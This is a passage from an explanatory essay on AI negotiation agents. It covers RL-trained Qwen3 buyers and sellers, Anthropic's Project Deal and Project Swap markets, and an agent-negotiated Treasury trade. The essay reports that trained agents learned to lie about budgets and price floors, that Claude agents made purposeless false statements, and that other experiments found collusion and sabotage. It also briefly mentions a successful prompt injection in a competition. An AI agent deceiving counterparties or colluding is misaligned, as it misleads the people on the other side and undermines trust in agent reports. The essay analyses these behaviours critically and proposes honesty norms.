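Training can still change how honest the buyer is, even though the reward doesn't depend on honesty. Suppose the seller accepts $30 seven times in ten after the false statement and five times in ten after the true one. The false statement then earns an average reward of 0.56 and the true one 0.40, so each update makes the false one a little more likely. If the seller had been better at ignoring such claims, or had walked out after hearing them, the same reward would have made the true statement more likely. In these games, the seller never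 learns the budget and the two never meet again, so a lie has no later consequences for the buyer. The untrained buyer lost the entire surplus by stating its budget honestly.

A fixed rule could catch some false claims, because the budget is in the prompt. If the buyer writes "my budget is $30", a program can compare that number with the real budget and subtract a penalty from the reward. "I can go no higher" is harder to check, since it might only mean that the buyer has decided to stop there. Judging such sentences would require another model, so the reward would no longer come from a simple rule. The buyer might also learn to avoid the penalty with a bluff, such as "My offer is $30, take it or leave it". The penalty wouldn't force it to reveal its budget.

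### When the same method undid the gains

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* had a very different result with GRPO. Its agents enter binding offers separately from their messages and can look up an item's past prices. They negotiate over 2,332 products from Amazon and Craigslist, for up to ten rounds each, and in about a third of the cases no deal would benefit both sides.

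The researchers first ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions. It got 77 per cent of the surplus and closed 96 per cent of possible deals. The trained buyer's very low opening offers are the same tactic from the other side, so a model can arrive at this tactic without being trained on prices.

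They then trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then practised negotiating with GPT-4.1, and their reward was their share of the surplus plus up to 1.5 points for correct commands and consistent offers. After each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which neither model had faced in training.

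| | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus per deal | GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| | o3-mini | 11% | 36% | 12% |
| 14B seller's deals | GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| | o3-mini | 95% | 41% | 96% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, which also worked against an unfamiliar opponent. For the cheapest fifth of products, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 2 to 32 per cent. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of the change. The researchers explain that the models learned to close deals because a deal could earn them something, while walking away always earned zero.

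That explanation fits the 14B seller well. After imitation, it closed 49 per cent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and got at most 68 per cent of the surplus in those deals, which is no more than 34 per cent of the surplus available overall. After reinforcement learning, it demanded less but earned more, because it got 40 per cent of the surplus in nearly every possible deal.

The explanation doesn't fit the 8B buyer. After imitation, it closed 70 per cent of deals with GPT-4.1 and got 41 per cent of the surplus in them, or about 28 per cent overall. After reinforcement learning, it got only 20 per cent of the surplus per deal, so its overall share would have fallen even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the buyer's profit, even against the opponent it had practised with. The points for correct commands may have outweighed the price, or the training may have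 worked badly.

The reward also gave zero for the surplus whether the model made a deal at a loss or no deal at all. When no worthwhile deal existed, the 8B seller still agreed to a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations with o3-mini before training, 0.25 per cent after imitation and 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25 per cent throughout. The 30B buyer, which lost a full point for exceeding its budget, almost completely stopped doing so. A model may therefore need an explicit penalty to learn its own limit, although the 14B seller rarely broke its limit even without one.

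It isn't clear why one study's buyer more than tripled its share of the surplus while the other's ended with the share it started with. The two studies used a similar number of negotiations, but the successful buyer was a larger model, faced a weaker partner and had a reward based almost entirely on price. The other study also penalized its models for moving far from what they had learned by imitation. An experiment that changed these conditions one at a time could show which mattered.

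### One seller and several buyers

A seller on an online marketplace often has several people asking about the same item and can't haggle with all of them at length. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 seller seven messages to divide among three buyers in private conversations, with at most three messages for any one buyer. The buyers' budgets were 40 to 55, 65 to 80, and 100 to 115 per cent of the list price. The seller didn't know which buyer had which budget and couldn't tell from their first offers, because all three had to open at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price.

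The reward was the profit on the sale divided by the profit at list price, capped at 1. Failing to reach a deal earned 0, and breaking a rule or selling below cost earned −1. One product had a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, so a sale at $32.50 earned 13.75 / 16.24, or about 0.85.

This seller learned in a different order from the buyer. At first it offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of games, but it stopped within the first 12 steps of training. By step 30 it was closing more deals, but with whichever buyer was easiest and at prices near its cost. Its prices rose only after that, along with the share of deals it made with the richest buyer.

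Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on new products with the same kind of buyers. They also ran a harder test with five buyers, nine messages, random budgets and free opening offers.

| Test | Seller | Reward | Deals | Share of possible profit, per deal | Deals with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers | Trained Qwen3 | 0.58 | 83% | 70% | 99.5% |
| | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.12 | 68% | 18% | 38% |
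| | Untrained Qwen3 | −0.15 | 36% | 5% | 57% |
| Five buyers | Trained Qwen3 | 0.54 | 71% | 77% | 71% |
| | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.40 | 95% | 42% | 47% |
| | Untrained Qwen3 | 0.06 | 74% | 19% | 56% |

GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all three buyers in the first test but sold to the richest only slightly more often than chance. Liu and colleagues credit the trained seller's success to careful probing and reading "subtle dialogue cues", but a simpler strategy may explain it. Only the richest buyer could pay the list price, and the next richest could pay at most 80 per cent of it. A seller that asked everyone for the list price and waited would usually get only one offer close to it. This strategy is less reliable when budgets are random, and the trained seller's rate of finding the richest buyer fell from 99.5 to 71 per cent in that case. A simple program that always asks for the list price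 would have been a useful control.

The seller also made false claims. In the $34.99 example, it told one buyer that it couldn't accept less than the list price and another that it couldn't go below $34.99, then sold to the first buyer for $32.50. The study didn't measure honesty. Buyers couldn't see each other's conversations, so a false report of a higher bid would have been just as hard to detect, and the reward wouldn't have penalized it either.

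### Learning to bargain or learning one opponent

A model that earns a high reward in training may have learned general skills, such as opening firmly and conceding slowly, or it may have found the weak points of one practice partner. Testing it on new products can't show which happened if the partner stays the same. Changing the partner's manner doesn't help much either if the same model plays every version. The five-buyer test has a similar weakness, because Liu and colleagues drew its buyers from three stages of a single training run.

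Opponents from another developer provide better evidence. The 30B buyer still did well against GPT-5.4, though it made fewer deals, and the smaller models' gains from imitation carried over to games against o3-mini. A scripted opponent like the one in TERMS-Bench would also allow comparison with a known best result. Nobody tested these trained models with people, who may take offence at an offer of $10 for a $70 cologne and can deal with someone else.

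The hardest test of a model is an opponent trained specifically to beat it, because this measures how exploitable the model is. Liu and colleagues came close to running this test. Their new seller practised against frozen copies of the trained 30B buyer from April. In the $34.99 example, the buyer had a budget of $38.37 and offered $10.45, then $18, and then $32.50, while the seller kept asking for the list price. The buyer kept 30 per cent of the surplus, compared with the 84 per cent it had averaged against its own practice partner.

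This is only one negotiation, and its rules fixed the buyer's opening offer and allowed it fewer messages than it had in training. But the result is consistent with the earlier one, in which the same buyer's reward was only 0.12 against a seller that refused almost every offer. The buyer had learned to hold out until the seller gave in, and it had faced very few sellers that wouldn't.

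## Project Deal and Project Swap: models that trade for people

In most of the games so far, the prompt specified the model's preferences exactly. An agent that trades for a real person has to find out what that person wants, and the person has to live with the result. In a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect users to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, and they expect the results to depend on how capable the agent is. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold the real belongings of the company's employees.

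### A week of trading in one office

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the prompt of that person's agent. Everyone had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic paid each person that amount, plus their earnings from sales and minus their spending, as a gift card.

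The market ran in Slack, the company's chat software. A program called on the agents in random order, and each agent could, on its turn, advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary English. Once trading began, the employees couldn't step in, and the agents closed deals without asking them. Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time, with the same people and goods. The employees honored the deals from only one of them, meeting afterward to hand over what their agents had sold. In that run, the agents closed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 a deal. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

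One employee, Rowan, asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In one run, it advertised for any kind of bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a folding bike in need of repair for about $75. Rowan's agent replied that it "ain't got much" and offered $55, and they settled on $65. It had practically announced its reservation price before it claimed to have little money. The final price was exactly halfway between the two offers, and Bianchi and colleagues had noticed the same habit of splitting the difference in GPT-4. Since the pose was Rowan's idea and plainly an act, it is poor evidence of a tendency to manipulate.

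Other false statements served no purpose. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had replied late because it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person on the internet. Cicero's claim to have been on the phone with its girlfriend probably had a similar cause.

### What the stronger model was worth

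In two of the runs, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent ran on either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, chosen at random. The employees didn't learn this until after they completed a survey at the end.

People differ in how much they have to sell and how attractive it is, which could hide a real effect of the model or look like one. Anthropic therefore compared each person with themselves, a technique called person fixed effects. Suppose one employee closes seven deals with Opus in one mixed run and four with Haiku in the other, while a second closes six with Opus and five with Haiku. The first closes three more deals with Opus and the second closes one more, for an average difference of two. Results from an employee who gets the same model both times provide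 little evidence about which model is better.

By this method, Opus users closed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand experiments. The gap is big compared with the average of about 5.4 deals per person (186 deals among 69 people, counting each deal for both its buyer and its seller).

Most of the extra deals seem to have been purchases. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if the seller had Opus, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100). Each person offered about eight items, so if the effect is real, it accounts for only about half a deal per person.

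The result also doesn't mean that a market full of Opus agents would trade more. Of the 782 deals across all four runs, 186 came from the all-Opus run that counted, and the other three runs averaged 199 each. Some of the deals that Opus agents made in the mixed runs may have been ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

To estimate the effect on prices, Anthropic used the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. In simplified form, the equation is

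price = item + run + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

S is 1 if the seller's agent was Opus and 0 if it was Haiku, and B is the same for the buyer's. The item term is what that item usually fetches, so the equation doesn't credit Opus for happening to sell a snowboard, and the run term allows for differences between the four markets. For an item that two Haiku agents would trade at $12, the median price in the experiment, the estimates give these prices:

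| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | $12.00 | $9.55 |
| Opus sells | $14.68 | $12.23 |

Two Opus agents trade at almost the same price as two Haiku agents, because the Opus buyer's and seller's advantages nearly cancel. When an Opus agent trades with a Haiku agent, the same item costs $5.13 more if Opus is selling than if it is buying, a difference of over 40 per cent of the median price.

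A simpler check gives a similar result. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid the price up. Haiku opened at $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

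Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the equation, probably because the two groups of buyers bought different things. Even the $2.45 may overstate the effect. Although the models were assigned by a draw, the agents chose which deals to make, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. That would also benefit the user, but it is a different advantage from haggling well.

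### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some employees wanted a friendly agent. One said that the other traders were his coworkers and he didn't want to come across as a haggler. Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read all the interviews and marked who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Those instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

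Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its evidence is stronger for the models than for the instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random, while people chose their own instructions and kept them in all four runs, so no item sold under both an aggressive and a friendly prompt. The aggressive sellers may have owned better things or had unrealistic ideas of what their things were worth. If a higher asking price brings in more money, giving the agent a higher price is also an instruction that works, and adjusting for asking price removes its effect.

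In the MIT competition, prompts had measurable effects but explained little of the variation between negotiations. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents do.

### Losses that people may not have noticed

After the trading, the employees rated their deals and saw what their agents had bought and sold in each of the four runs. Of the 69 employees, 61 ranked the runs from best to worst and 52 finished the whole survey. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction 0.2 points higher than Haiku users did on a seven-point scale, a difference that again could easily be due to chance.

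Twenty-eight people had Opus trade for them in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the result of their Opus run, and 11 preferred the result of their Haiku run. Anthropic writes that people with the weaker model got worse deals but "didn't seem to notice", and warns that this kind of inequality could develop unnoticed.

That worry is reasonable, but the survey is too small to show whether people noticed. If they had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. The survey could also have missed a real preference. With 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider is statistically significant, and even if two-thirds of all users would prefer their Opus results, a sample this size would produce such a split less than four times in ten. The 17 people are 61 per cent of the group, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere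 from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent.

The fairness scale has a further problem if one end means unfair to the buyer and the other means unfair to the seller. Ratings of deals where an Opus agent sold at a high price or bought at a low one could then cancel out, giving an average of 4 even if people noticed the unfairness in both. A clearer measure would ask each person whether a deal was unfair to them.

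The prices therefore deserve more confidence than the survey answers. Each person made several deals and many items sold more than once, so even a group of 69 gives fairly good evidence that Opus got better terms. But each person ranked their results only once, so there is little evidence about what they perceived.

Still, these employees could compare four versions of the same week, while most users would see only the price their own agent got. Without that comparison, the seller who got $38 for the broken bike could not have known that another agent could have got $65. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

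### Ten books and a five-minute chat

At the exchange of goods, one employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had matched his taste perfectly but evidently had no information about the snowboard he owned. Better negotiating would have lowered the price without preventing the duplicate purchase.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, measures how well agents capture the preferences of the people they trade for. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away. In all, 201 employees took part, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid. Each chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and their agent then entered a trading floor to get them a book they would enjoy.

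The participants also ranked ten books by how much each interested them. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that they gave these rankings to their agents, but Anthropic describes the rankings as a way to score how well the agents represented their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's own ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so the agent typically ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

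Anthropic calls this 61 per cent score surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but it is not very far above the 50 per cent expected from chance. An agent would get the same score if it knew its owner's preference for 22 per cent of the pairs and guessed the rest at random. An agent that swaps one book for another based on such predictions would make its owner worse off in about two swaps out of five, however skilfully it bargains, unless it trades only when it is fairly sure which book the owner prefers.

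This fits Anthropic's finding that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Tests such as TERMS-Bench miss this source of failure because they give the model its values as numbers. A longer interview, a look at the owner's bookshelf or a question before the final swap might help more than further training in haggling.

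Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The researchers, rather than the participants, now chose how the agents should behave, which addresses the weakness in Project Deal. According to Realtid, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus raised the score by about 0.12, six times as much.

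If 0 means getting the last of ten books on a list and 1 means getting the first, each place on the list is worth 0.11. The better model then moves its user up by about one place, while ruthlessness moves the user up by less than a fifth of a place. NDTV Profit reports that the cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that every participant got one.

### A market among colleagues

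In both experiments, Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff. It sells Opus and Haiku, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the more capable model gets better deals. The random draw in Project Deal makes that finding hard to dismiss, and Anthropic also reports the results that didn't reach statistical significance. But nobody outside the company ran the markets, and neither experiment tested how Claude would trade with another developer's agents.

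The market was also unusually friendly. The volunteers were coworkers selling things they no longer wanted and spending $100 that the company had given them. They would hand over the goods in person, so they had little reason to cheat. Anthropic says that it didn't make the market especially competitive. It expects that agents working for companies might face very different incentives, as well as attempts to extract their secrets or slip them instructions through prompt injection. An entry in the MIT competition had already used prompt injection successfully.

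Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports less reassuring results from experiments with groups of Claude agents, which produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Anthropic acknowledges that little is known about how agents behave in complex, real settings with many other agents.

### A Treasury trade that people approved

In November 2026, *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, reported that AI agents acting for Microsoft and the bank BNY had negotiated the sale of a US Treasury security. The agents haggled and agreed on a price, and people then approved the deal. The companies called it the first trade of its kind.

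Microsoft's treasury department told its agent in advance what would count as a satisfactory trade. The exchange then went through BNY's control layer, which admitted only authorised agents and required both sides to confirm that they understood the terms the same way. This confirmation reduces the risk that one agent mistakes a remark for a firm offer. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* adds that the system, called the Agentic Negotiation Protocol, records the messages, control checks and human decisions. An auditor could use this record to check whether an agent's messages stayed within its instructions.

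Treasury bills are easy for agents to trade because bills of the same issue are interchangeable and dealers quote prices all day. A manager approving a trade can therefore see at once whether the price is reasonable. BNY wants to extend the system to short-term lending against securities, foreign-exchange payments, collateral terms and contracts, where there is more to discuss and less to compare the result with. The trade is a proof of concept, and a single trade can't show whether agents get better prices than human dealers. According to The Business Times, the agents were more polite to each other than traders usually are. In a survey of finance chiefs cited by PYMNTS, 32 per cent expressed high interest in using agents to manage their company's cash, while 47 per cent would give agents no access.

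Human approval would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, and it can catch a price outside the agreed limits. It is much less useful against the kind of loss that Haiku users suffered in Project Deal. These users thought their deals were fair afterwards, so they would presumably have approved them.

### What an agent owes its user and the other side

A month before the report of the Treasury trade, the Financial Times (2026) wrote in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's account of the article, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company wanted to learn how lawyers represent their clients while still honouring fair outcomes. Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms" for cases in which its users' interests conflict. The agents might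 haggle over purchases, settle disputes with customer service or bargain for a higher salary. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, according to Realtid.

An agent has to keep its user's limit secret, but it can do that without lying. The trained Qwen3 buyer lied when it said "I can go no higher" with $26 of its budget left. A norm that permits secrecy but forbids false statements about limits would protect the other side from such claims, though it would cost the user some money whenever the lie would have worked. Project Swap suggests that agents can lose little by showing restraint, at least in a friendly market where the cooperative agents lost only 0.02.

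Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. Frequent questions would correct mistaken guesses about what the user wants, but answering them would take some of the effort the agent was supposed to save. It is also unclear how much an agent should distrust other agents. An agent that believes everything it is told is easy to exploit, but without some trust it can't learn from the other side which trades would benefit both, and may miss them.

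One idea is a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. It could assure a seller's agent that the buyer's agent has authority to buy. But if the document contains the user's limit and the other side can read it, they learn what the agent should keep secret, so the proof of authority would have to be separate from the instructions.

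The report on Project Swap, as Realtid summarizes it, draws on the rules for human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. An agent that agrees with its owner on 61 per cent of pairs might fail that test.

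A licence wouldn't make all agents equally good. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that agents could give expert help to people who could never afford a negotiator, but that the gap would widen if the strongest agents went mainly to those with the most money. In Project Deal the gap was a few dollars an item, but the same relative difference would be far more serious on a salary or a lease.

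The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect because a law firm would not normally represent both sides of a negotiation. Claude represented everyone in both of Anthropic's markets, so it could easily end up on both sides of an ordinary sale. If one user pays for a stronger Claude and gets $5 more for a used bike, the $5 may come from another Anthropic customer.
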